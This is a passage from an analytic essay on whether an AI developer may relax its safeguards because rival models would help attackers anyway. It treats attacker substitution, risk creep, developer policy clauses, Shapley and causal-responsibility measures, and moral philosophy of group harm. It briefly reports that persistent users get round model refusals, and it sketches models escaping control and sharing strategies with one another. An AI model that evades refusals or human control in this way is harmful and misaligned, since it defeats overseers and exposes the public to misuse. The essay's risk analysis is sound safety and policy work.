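The claim therefore depends heavily on what people do after a model refuses. Williams and colleagues judge that switching models is probably easy, but they offer no data on attackers' behaviour. Laboratory tests by AISI and by Jones and colleagues show that a persistent person can get round refusals, but they don't measure how many attackers are persistent.

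A refused attacker can rephrase the request, try another model, carry on without AI or give up. A's safeguards would make no difference only if almost everyone they stopped tried another model, found one that helped and succeeded with it. If three in ten give up instead, A's safeguards prevent those attacks even if B refuses nobody.

Whether an attacker refused by one model will turn to another probably depends on the attacker. A criminal group that makes its living from ransomware has good reason to open an account elsewhere, and may already have several. Someone acting on a passing grievance, who doesn't know one model from another, may not bother. If so, the claim that one more model adds little risk is more plausible for experienced attackers than for novices, who gain the most from an AI model's help.

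Developers could find out more about where refused users go, but no single developer has the whole record. Developer A can see that an account went quiet after a refusal, but not whether the owner moved to developer B or lost interest, and B sees only a new customer. The two would have to compare their records of banned users, and even that would miss anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model. Police sometimes recover an attacker's devices, whose history might show which models the person tried and in what order, but this evidence would cover only attackers who had been caught.

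### Accidents and loss of control

So far the argument has relied on an attacker who looks for a model that will help, but accidents happen to people who aren't looking for a harmful model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a model that offers bad health advice, feeds a user's delusions or assists a suicide attempt. A person in distress talks to whichever model is already on their phone. If B's model handles such conversations badly, B's users are at risk. If A then relaxes its own safeguards, A's users are at risk too. The harm grows with the number of people exposed, so A can't infer from B's poor record that its own change would be harmless.

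Williams and colleagues suspect that more deployments of a risky model would also increase what they call structural risks, which arise when models reshape the institutions and incentives around them.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. Here too, each company's model adds to the total risk. If A's model and B's model each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escaping would be almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other worse, for example by exchanging code or strategies. The risks could overlap if both models had the same flaw and failed in the same circumstances, but a company would need evidence of that before concluding that its own model adds little risk.

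This creates a problem for OpenAI's clause, which covers every category of risk that the Preparedness Framework tracks. One of these is AI self-improvement, where OpenAI is concerned that AI capabilities could accelerate too fast for people to follow. That danger needs no attacker, so the fact that attackers can use other models doesn't justify weaker safeguards against it. OpenAI would have to rely on something more like Anthropic's argument about pace, or on its own condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase. If OpenAI applied that condition strictly, it could rarely use the clause in this category.

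### How standards erode

Even a company that made all these assessments correctly could contribute to a gradual loss of protection. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this might happen.

If one developer abandons a safeguard, competitors that measure themselves against the weakest model on the market may lower theirs to avoid a commercial disadvantage. The least responsible company would then set the standard for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar warning about irresponsible actors, even though its own members wrote the clauses that allow this. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the process could have begun before anyone had released a model, since it was enough for another developer to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two companies with such a clause could both have lowered their safeguards because each expected the other to go ahead without them.

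OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The promise rules out the worst version of that race, in which companies take turns undercutting each other. OpenAI couldn't match B or go below it, and if every other company made the same promise, none of them would fall below B either.

However, the other companies could all come close to B's level of protection. OpenAI doesn't specify how much more protective than B it would remain, and if B weakened its safeguards again, the minimum for everyone else would fall too. If B's model is open-weight, the promise requires very little, because nearly any company that can monitor its users and close their accounts is already more protective. But a capable open-weight model is the most likely reason for using the clause.

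The promise is also hard to reconcile with the reason for the clause. If attackers can move freely to B, any protection OpenAI keeps above B's level prevents little harm. If they can't, reducing OpenAI's protection towards B's level would let some of them succeed. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase therefore matters more than the promise, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

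Standards can also erode through many small increases in risk, even if no company defects. Suppose company A releases a model that adds slightly to the total risk, and A judges the increase acceptable. Company B then compares its next model with a world that includes A's, finds another slight increase and accepts it, and company C does the same. Each company has described its own increase truthfully, but nobody has decided whether the total is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace it to the choice of a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, which makes the accumulating risk harder for outsiders to notice. They recommend that developers name their baseline,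 disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

OpenAI's promise to stay above a weaker rival doesn't protect against this kind of erosion, because every company could keep the promise while the total risk rose. Anthropic's current policy addresses accumulation more directly, since Anthropic commits to reporting the absolute level of risk as well as its own share. But reporting the risk doesn't stop it from rising, and under the same policy the board and the trust may approve a release even after Anthropic has declared the industry-wide risk to be high.

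A company that relaxes its safeguards also takes a legal risk. Williams and colleagues observe that the company would struggle to call a harm unforeseeable if it had installed a safeguard against that harm and then removed it. They also use the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines to argue that other suppliers' failures might not excuse the company.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company's standards from falling below its peers', but the baseline could still decline. In September 2026 OpenAI called for firmer, international standards with agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It wanted them partly to solve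 collective action problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. At the end of November, RBC-Ukraine reported, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. If such a rule applied to B, B's weak safeguards would breach it and would give A no grounds for weakening its own. The rule would not have this effect if B had never agreed to it and no government was willing to compel B to comply.

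## Calculating each developer's share of a risk

There are several ways to calculate how much risk a developer's model adds. They give different figures for the same three developers because they measure different things, and a developer that can choose its own method will often find one that gives it a favorable figure.

### Total risk and the last entrant

Suppose that the attacker tries each available model once against the company's network, and let p be the chance that an attempt with a given model succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the attacker fails only if every attempt fails. The total risk from n models is therefore

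1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If A's, B's and C's models each have an independent 50% chance of leading to the harm, the total risk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 87.5%. With only A's and B's models it would be 75%, so C adds 12.5 percentage points as the last entrant. But the three models are equally capable, so A or B would also add 12.5 points if counted last. These three contributions total 37.5 points, which leaves 50 of the 87.5 points not assigned to any developer.

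Those 50 missing points are the chance that the harm would be overdetermined. If the attacker runs all three models, even after one succeeds, A's, B's and C's models each have a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, and there is a 50% chance that at least two succeed. A last entrant's contribution is the chance that the harm would depend on its model alone, so it leaves out the cases where two or more models succeed.

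When the individual risks are small, the amounts each developer would add as the last entrant sum to nearly the total risk. Three models with a 1% chance each produce a total risk of 2.97%, and these contributions add up to 2.94 percentage points. With ten models at 50% each, the total risk is 99.9%, yet every developer can truthfully claim to add less than a tenth of a point. A developer can therefore most easily support a claim to make no difference when the market is full of dangerous models.

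Independence is a strong assumption, since rival developers use similar technology and their models may succeed or fail against the same targets. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that the company's network has a flaw that all three models can exploit, and without the flaw none of them can get in. The total risk is then only 50%, the same as it would be with any one of the models alone. Every developer's last-entrant contribution is therefore zero, which leaves the entire risk unassigned.

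A developer in C's position would therefore report 12.5 points or nothing, depending on how closely its model's successes match its rivals'. Measuring this overlap would require running all the models against many different networks. Success rates on a single test range, such as those AISI publishes for "The Last Ones", can't show it.

### A third developer in a race

A participant in an online debate about marginal risk gave a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making such a system safe. The first system built decides the outcome because it stops any later one. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%. The third therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth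 of the total, even though any one of the developers alone would create a risk of 72%.

The example was a reply to a critic of marginal risk, who had reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. The example successfully corrects that estimate, and the critic accepted it. But it assumes that a third competitor doesn't make the other two hurry. If the extra competition cut each developer's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24% and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points, nearly three times as much as in the example. The calculation also takes the other developers' plans as given. If all three could agree to stop, the relevant figure for that decision would be the full 89.28 points.

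The same critic pointed out that a limit on marginal risk is easy to evade. A developer limited to adding one point per release can split a five-point advance into five releases. A monthly limit on each developer would prevent that, but ten developers each adding a point a month would still raise the total by ten points a month. This is a numerical example of what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, and only a limit on the total would stop it.

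### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides up the whole total and leaves nothing over. It is a party's average added contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Write v(S) for the risk when only the developers in group S have released their models. Developer i's Shapley value is then

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

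where S runs through every group that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of developers in it. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

With three independent models at 50% each, a developer adds 50 points if it comes first, 25 if it comes second and 12.5 if it comes third. Each position is equally likely, so each developer's share is the average, 29.2 points, and the three shares sum to 87.5. With the shared flaw, a developer adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing otherwise, so its share is 16.7 points.

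Now suppose that B's model has no safeguards and always succeeds, while A's and C's models refuse so often that each succeeds only 20% of the time. The total risk is 100%. B adds 100 points if it comes first, 80 if it comes second and 64 if it comes last, which averages 81.3. A adds 20 points if it comes first, 16 if it comes after C but before B, and nothing if it comes after B. A averages 9.3 points, as does C. If each developer reported only what it adds as the last entrant, A and C would both report zero.

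If A drops its safeguards and its model also succeeds every time, the total risk stays at 100%. But A's Shapley value rises from 9.3 to 46.7 points, while B's falls from 81.3 to 46.7 although B has changed nothing. Charging developers in proportion to their Shapley values would therefore give A a good reason to keep its safeguards, which may be what a regulator wants. But if A dropped them anyway, it would be charged more for a decision that had no effect on the risk from this attacker, and B would be charged 43% less because of A's decision.

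*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the four properties that make Shapley values attractive. The shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two risks are added together, so are the shares. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the increase in risk from computer crime among factors in a risk model, not among developers.

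In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) adapt the Shapley value to divide responsibility among parties who could have prevented a harm but didn't. In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have left the first car with a 20% chance of sliding into the junction anyway, and the second with a 60% chance. If both had braked, the risk of a crash would still have been 12%. Mu and Najib leave out those 12 percentage points and divide the other 88, giving 64 to the first car and 24 to the second. The first car gets more because braking was more likely to stop it.

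Two lessons carry over to AI developers. Anyone dividing a risk among them should first subtract the part that would exist without their models, such as the chance that the attacker gets in unaided. And a developer that leaves off an effective safeguard it had available is more responsible than one whose best safeguard would probably have failed.

### What averaging over orders hides

The Shapley value gives every possible order of release equal weight, including those that never happened. If A released first, then B, then C, the actual additions were 50, 25 and 12.5 points. The average of 29.2 points doesn't show that A created more than half of the risk when no other model was available. But using the actual order would reward C for releasing an equally dangerous model last.

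Calculating the shares separately for each period solves part of the problem. Suppose that A releases its model in January, B and C release theirs in July, and one attacker strikes in the spring and another in the autumn. The spring attacker has only A's model, so the 50% risk is A's alone. In the autumn all three models are available, and each developer's share is 29.2 percentage points. Over the year we should expect 1.375 successful attacks, of which A's share is 0.79 and B's and C's are 0.29 each.

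A's release may also have mattered because it led the others to follow, by showing that the capability was possible or that customers would pay for it. Suppose that B and C would never have released without A. Any group without A then carries zero risk, and adding A to a group also adds the risk from the developers already in it. Under this assumption, A's Shapley value is 70.8 points, and B's and C's are 8.3 each. The method can therefore reflect the importance of a first release, but only if someone has already worked out what the other developers would have done without it, which is usually the most contested fact in the case.

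### Actual causation

All these figures are forecasts. After an attack, the question is which models caused it and how much each contributed.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of a particular event. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether B's model ran and whether the records survived, and equations that fix the value of each variable given the others. An event is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the harm must have happened. Second, the harm must depend on the event under some permitted setting of the other variables, called a contingency. Third, the cause must include nothing superfluous, so dropping a cigarette may be a cause of a fire, but dropping a cigarette *and sneezing* is not.

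Whether a model counts as a cause can depend on which contingencies the definition permits. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow us to suppose, within certain limits, that other parties acted differently from how they did. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) allows us only to hold other facts as they actually were. Under all three versions, only the model that the attacker used is a cause in cases of pre-emption. The results differ when an attacker runs A's and B's models in parallel and both wipe the records at once. Each model is then a cause under the earlier versions, but under the 2015 version only the pair is a cause and each model is "part of a cause".

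Halpern shows that this becomes awkward when the contributions are unequal. In his example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, each company is a cause under the earlier versions, but only the two together are under the 2015 version. If it takes 80, the larger polluter alone is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the earlier versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause, but only if the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern doubts that there is a clear right answer, and notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause too.

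### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on the 2001 definition to measure how much a cause mattered. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on that party. A but-for cause requires no changes, so it scores 1. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If three models each complete the attack at the same moment, two of them would have to be absent before the harm depended on the third, so each scores 1/3. In general, when there are n causes and each is sufficient on its own, each scores 1/n.

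The scores don't have to add up to 1, so their resemblance to equal shares of the harm is a coincidence. In a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, for a total of 6. In the earlier example of the 15,000 fake orders, where any two of the three models could have crashed the system, each model scores 1/2, for a total of 1.5. A court would have to rescale the scores before using them to divide a bill, and Chockler and Halpern don't claim otherwise.

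In cases of pre-emption, the score depends on how we model the situation. If we may suppose that the attacker lost access to A's model and that B's and C's models still stayed idle, A scores 1. But that contingency is odd, because an attacker who lost A's model would have used B's. If we rule it out, we have to suppose that B's and C's models were both unavailable, and A scores only 1/3, so an expert witness for A would presumably favour ruling it out. B and C score zero in either case. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the story of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, where Suzy scores 1 or 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) reviews a refinement of the definition that considers how normal a contingency is, which is one way to justify excluding the odd one.

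Chockler and Halpern's other measure, the degree of blame, is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations it thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if an attack is certain and A thinks the attacker equally likely to pick any of three models, A's degree of blame is 1/3 on the view that the chosen model scores 1. We can also use the beliefs that A *should* have had, so that a developer couldn't lower its degree of blame by declining to test its model.

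### Counterexamples

Beckers argues that the Halpern-Pearl definition is the wrong basis for judging responsibility. In one of his examples, a man loads a gun for a gunman, who never fires it. A second gunman uses his own weapon to kill a prisoner, but only because the first held back. Intuitively, the loader did not cause the death. But the 2015 version of the definition counts the loading as part of a cause, because if the gun had been empty and the first gunman had pulled the trigger, the second would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived.

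The same structure could arise with AI models. Developer B publishes an open-weight model, and a criminal downloads it but never uses it. A second criminal attacks a company with developer A's model, but would not have done so if the first had attacked it. Under the definition, B's release is part of a cause of the harm even though nobody ran B's model, so the definition is a poor guide to which developers should answer for an attack.

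Beckers also discusses an example from Rosenberg and Glymour in which the 2015 version errs in the opposite direction. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder. They always obey him, and they all shoot at the same moment. Under the 2015 version, only the leader is a cause of the death. Similarly, if B released its model only because A had done so, and the attacker ran both at once, B would not be a cause even though its model sent the fatal command. In reply to other counterexamples, Halpern has added variables that record how the harm came about. This often gives the intuitive answer, but the verdict then depends on who draws up the causal model.

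Beckers prefers a version of the NESS test. A chain of NESS causes must link the act to the harm, and there must be an alternative act that would not have caused the harm by the same route or part of it. For responsibility, he adds a condition about beliefs. Suppose two assassins each feel certain the other will shoot. Neither thinks that holding fire would make the death less likely, so neither is responsible under a rule based only on the likelihood of the death. Beckers finds this unacceptable. On his rule, a party should first make the harm as unlikely as it can, and then, among the options that do this equally well, choose the one that makes the party least likely to be the cause.

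If developer A is sure its rivals would supply the attacker, it is in the same position as the assassins. Beckers's formula for the degree of responsibility adds the increase in the probability of harm to α times the increase in the probability of *causing* it. If the harm was certain anyway and the attacker had a one in three chance of choosing A's model, A's degree of responsibility after its model is used is 0 + α/3. Whether A bears any responsibility then depends on α, the weight we give to causing a harm that would have happened anyway. Beckers leaves the value of α open, and accepting the no-difference argument in effect sets it to zero.

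### Redundant agents

The problem of missing shares also arises in systems made of many AI agents. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, describe "attribution laundering", in which a system could spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Ordinary competition between developers produces the same redundancy without anyone planning it.

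Sardianos and colleagues propose replaying an incident from sealed records, first with each agent removed in turn and then with all of them removed together. They subtract the sum of the individual effects from the joint effect and divide the result by the joint effect. In the attack on the company, only removing all three models prevents the loss, so the result is 1, indicating that the harm depended on the group and on no single member. If the attack had needed both A's and B's models, removing either one would have prevented it, and the result would be −1. For the forecast with three independent models at 50%, the formula gives 0.57, which is the 50 points not covered by the individual effects divided by the joint effect of 87.5 points.

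The investigators then repeat the replay while holding some agents to what they actually did. This identifies A's model as a cause, and they report that they had to hold two other models, B's and C's, fixed to show it. Sardianos and colleagues do not convert that number into a degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's k counts the facts we change, and we change none under the 2015 definition, which HANSARD uses.

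HANSARD is still a design, not a working system. Its central measure is uncalibrated, and engineers who duplicate agents for reliability would produce a high score without hiding anything. The method also needs a faithful replay, which may be impossible when a developer updates a closed model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues would let investigators name a responsible party only if independent records from separate organisations agreed. An attack with an open-weight model on a private machine would rarely leave such records.

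### The responsibility gap

Some researchers in logic start from a stricter idea, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) apply this idea to two factories that each have 20 kilograms of pollutant, when 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may pollute. So if the fish die, neither factory is responsible, even if only one of them polluted. Jiang and Naumov call the set of such outcomes the responsibility gap.

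The gap shrinks if factory B decides after factory A and knows what A did. If A kept its waste, B can save the fish by keeping its own, so B is responsible if it pollutes. If A polluted, the fish will die whatever B does, and again nobody is responsible for their death. But A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. With three factories acting in turn, the first has third-order responsibility if it pollutes. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n parties each act once in sequence, some party is always responsible at the nth order or below.

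If developers A, B and C released equally dangerous models in that order, this approach would single out A, whereas the Shapley value treats all three alike. Singling out A seems right if no other model was available when A released. However, the approach excuses B and C at every level once A has released, even though they added equally dangerous models. It also suits a river better than a software market, where developers release many models, often decide before they know what their rivals will do, and cannot guarantee that an attack will never succeed.

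The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit also used this idea. Jiang and Naumov worry that holding a group responsible lets its members blame each other.

The gap is hard to design away in advance. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when everyone can see the earlier moves, a procedure for reaching a yes-or-no decision has no gap only if every possible course of events includes a point at which a single party, called a dictator, can secure either answer. A market of independent developers has no dictator over whether a capability becomes available. A regulator able to block every release would close the gap for harms that require a model, because it could have prevented them. Under this definition, the regulator would then be responsible,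 but still no developer would be.

### Matching the figure to the question

The table applies the main measures to three equally capable models. The degree of responsibility is calculated for an attacker who runs all three in parallel and succeeds with at least one.

| Measure | Question | Three independent models at 50% | Three models with one shared 50% flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | How likely is the harm with every model available? | 87.5% | 50% |
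| Last-entrant contribution | How much would the risk fall if this developer alone withdrew its model? | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Shapley value | What is each developer's share if the shares must cover the whole risk and treat equal contributors equally? | 29.2 points | 16.7 points |
| Degree of responsibility | How close did the harm come to depending on this model? | 1, 1/2 or 1/3 for each model that succeeds, depending on how many do | 1/3 |

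A government deciding how much danger the public should face needs to know the total risk. If its rivals' plans are fixed, a developer deciding whether to withdraw one model is right to look at that model's last-entrant contribution, but it can't use that figure to show that the industry is safe. The Shapley value could help divide the cost of a compensation fund, although the fund's administrators might prefer to base shares on how much each model is used.

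These figures do not determine who is to blame. Suppose that A spent a year testing its model and installed the best safeguards available, but an ingenious attacker got past them, while B did no testing. If both models have a 50% chance of success, A and B have the same last-entrant contribution and the same Shapley value. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a party's intentions and alternatives, though they think moral judgement requires both, and Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues want their system to report the evidence and the measure, "never a verdict", and cite an experiment in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements of responsibility.

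## Moral responsibility for harms that groups cause

Premise (2) of the no-difference argument limits a supplier's responsibility to the difference its own model made. Some moral philosophers reject this limit, while others accept it but deny that it excuses most of the people who rely on it. They developed their accounts for cases of murder, pollution, voting and charity. The accounts differ on the responsibility of developer A, whose model the attacker used, and of B and C, whose models were available but not used. The comparison here assumes that all three developers knew their models could carry out the intrusion and released them with weak safeguards, and that the attacker could not have succeeded without a model.

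### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither X nor Y harmed the man in the sense that matters morally, because he would have died even if one of them had not fired. Parfit measures harm and benefit this way because, if you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that someone else will save the life if you don't, you do more good by saving the arm.

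But it would be absurd to conclude that X and Y did nothing wrong. Parfit avoids this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. He argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other ...". So even if a supplier is right that its model made no difference, that does not show that the supplier did nothing wrong.

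Parfit applies the same principle to pre-emption. X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. Given what the other did, neither made the victim's situation worse. But he would have lived if both had acted differently, so together they harmed him and both acted wrongly. In the attack on the company, A is like Y, who killed the victim, and B and C are like X, whose poison never had time to work. By this principle, all three releases were wrong, whichever model the attacker picked.

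### Who belongs to the group

Parfit's principle needs a limit, because we can always add uninvolved people to a group. If X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the harm by acting differently. This seems to work well for the three suppliers. If only one or two of them had withheld their models, the attacker would have used one that remained, so the smallest group of suppliers is A, B and C. A fourth developer whose model was too weak for the intrusion does not belong to this group.

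However, the attacker could have prevented the harm alone, by not attacking. If "smallest" means having the fewest members, the smallest group is the attacker, and all three developers escape responsibility. A sole supplier would not escape responsibility, because it too could have prevented the harm alone. A would therefore escape responsibility as soon as B and C entered the market, which is the kind of result Parfit wanted to avoid. We can repair the rule by taking "smallest" to mean that the group has no unnecessary members. The attacker then forms one such group and the three developers form another, while Astaire still belongs to neither.

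Another problem arises when a harm requires several contributions and more than enough are made. Suppose the attacker gets fake orders from five developers' models, and the orders from any two would have crashed the company's ordering system. Four of the five developers would have had to withhold their models to prevent the crash. Any four would do, so there are five smallest groups, and each developer belongs to four of them. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue case where four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred miners and five people do so. He says that the five together save the miners, but he admits that his rule needs an addition to cover the case. One natural addition is to include everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups, which includes all five developers and still excludes Astaire.

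The rule can condemn too many suppliers. Suppose the attacker could also have used a testing tool that a reputable company sells to security staff. The attack would have gone ahead unless that company had withheld its product too, so the company belongs to the group. Parfit says only that membership *may* make an act wrong. When he discusses a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to the pain of a thousand victims, he adds the condition that each torturer knows what they are doing together and believes that enough others will take part. A similar condition would clear a toolmaker that had no reason to expect misuse, but many makers of security tools know that criminals use them. To excuse those companies, we would have to weigh the good their tools do, and B and C could ask us to do the same for their models.

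The rule can also count too few agents as wrongdoers. In another version of the poisoning story, Y kills the victim only because X has already poisoned him and because the killing will save someone else's life. X alone could have prevented the death, so under the rule X is the whole group and Y does nothing wrong. That verdict is plausible because Y had a good reason. But the rule would leave Y out of the group even if Y had killed for fun, as long as Y would not have killed a healthy man. Similarly, if B and C released their models only because A had released one, A alone could have prevented the harm, so the rule would leave B and C out of the group, however careless they were.

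### Whether each member acts wrongly

In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) gave up the argument and acknowledged a debt to the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson's objection starts from the observation that a group may have an option that none of its members has. X and Y could together have spared the victim, but neither could have done so alone, so we can say that the pair acted wrongly without saying that either of them did. Parfit compares this to how people can be strong together although each is weak. On this view, A, B and C together did wrong, but none of them did wrong individually, given what the others did. The company that lost its records would have a complaint against the industry but not against any developer in it.

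Parfit confined this conclusion to what he calls objective wrongness, which depends on all the relevant facts, even those nobody could have known. Blame depends on what people had reason to believe. If X and Y each fired without knowing about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to fire together, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. So a developer that released its model without knowing whether its rivals would release theirs can't escape blame by appealing to Jackson's objection, and neither can developers that encouraged one another to release.

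Other philosophers have tried to defend the judgement that each member acts wrongly. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, argues that an act can be wrong because of its causal relation to a harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. X's shot is wrong because of what it did or tended to do to the victim, not merely because X belongs to a group. Petersson points out that people who pollute or overfish may have nothing else in common, so we can tell who belongs to the group only by each person's causal role.

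This view clearly covers A, whose model destroyed the records, but it is less clear whether it covers B and C. Petersson relies on an act's tendency to cause the harm, and releasing a dangerous model does, in some sense, tend to cause it. However, in the poisoning case the poison was already in the victim's body when Y killed him, whereas the attacker never opened an account with B or C.

Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, reply with a principle called moral harmony, which holds that if everyone involved does what they have reason to do, the best attainable outcome will follow. On this principle, when a group produces a worse outcome than it could have, at least one member must have ignored a reason to act differently. If A, B and C were in the same position when they released their models, either all of them had such a reason or none did, so the principle implies that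 all of them did. Jackson's supporters can reject the principle because it rules out from the start any case in which everyone acts rightly and the result is bad. But they must then accept that three developers could, with full knowledge of the facts, create a dangerous situation between them when none of them had any reason to act differently.

### Taking part without a shared plan

Intentions can also connect an individual to what a group does. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) summarises Christopher Kutz's account from 2000, in which people take part in a collective act if they intend to do their part in a joint project. A lookout for a gang of burglars takes part in the burglary even if nobody comes by and no lookout was needed.

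Competing developers share no such project. A, B and C don't intend to help anyone wipe a company's records, and each would probably prefer that the other two had no model to sell. On Kutz's account, therefore, none of them participates in the attack, not even A, whose model the attacker used. That would change if A had designed its model for criminals. If all three lobbied together against a law that would have required stronger safeguards, they would share responsibility for defeating it, but that is different from sharing responsibility for every attack that follows.

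Nefsky doubts that participation can explain why anyone should contribute to a good cause, let alone avoid contributing to a bad one, if the contribution is useless. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand thirsty men lie in the desert. The people can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to notice. Someone who thinks that adding a pint would achieve nothing will not be persuaded that they should add it to "do their part", because it isn't clear how a useless act could be part of the rescue.

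Kutz sometimes suggests that contributing matters because it expresses concern. Nefsky answers that people could express their concern just as well by holding up a banner and keeping their water. The same objection applies to developers. If A's only duty were to express concern about misuse, it could meet that duty by publishing a statement and leaving its safeguards unchanged.

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of an intention. As Nefsky describes their view, people participate in a harm if they add to a quantity that causes the harm because enough others also add to it. B and C added to the supply of dangerous models, so they would count as participants along with A.

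Nefsky objects that this account counts harmless people as participants. In her example, two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who cannot swim. A passer-by gets into the water to rescue him and raises the level by an amount that could not affect his chances. Because the rescuer has raised the water level, the account implies that they participate in the drowning and have a moral reason, though an outweighed one, to stay on the bank. A security firm that publishes a model for defenders would be in a similar position if the model could do a few steps of an intrusion but could never help anyone complete one. We could exclude the firm by counting only models that can complete the intrusion. But then we would be asking whether a contribution could help bring about the harm, which Nefsky thinks we should have asked from the start.

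### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky herself proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that voters sometimes see their vote as real progress towards their candidate's victory, even though they don't expect it to change the result, and she believes they are right about something important.

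Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the conditions under which an act can help cause an outcome without being superfluous. The act must be able to be part of what causes the outcome. When the person acts, it must also be possible that the outcome will occur, and possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way. Nefsky illustrates the last condition with a driver who adds money to a parking meter that already has enough to last until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer sees time left on the meter and doesn't write a ticket. Nefsky thinks the extra money helped cause this but was superfluous, because there was never any danger of a ticket for lack of money.

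Nefsky mainly discusses reasons to contribute to good outcomes, but the conditions also apply to harms. When the first developer releases its model, the attack might still not happen for lack of a suitable model, so the release can help to bring it about. The same may be true of the second and third releases if the earlier models are closed, because the earlier developers could still strengthen their safeguards. But once a good enough open-weight model is in circulation, this attacker will always have a model to use, so any later release is superfluous for that attack.

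The verdict therefore depends on the order of release, not on whose model the attacker used. If B had already published an open-weight model that would have served equally well, A's release was superfluous even though the attacker used A's model to destroy the records. Parfit had earlier argued similarly that a person who arrives with a pint of water when the cart is already full has no moral reason to add it, because the group of helpers is already large enough.

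Nefsky distinguishes cases in which the outcome is still open from those in which it is already settled, and her account explains why individual acts matter in the open cases. She treats it as a separate problem whether people have a moral reason not to be a cause of a harm that will happen anyway, and she is sympathetic to the idea that they sometimes do. A might have such a reason, but B and C would not, at least for this attack, because their models were not a cause of it.

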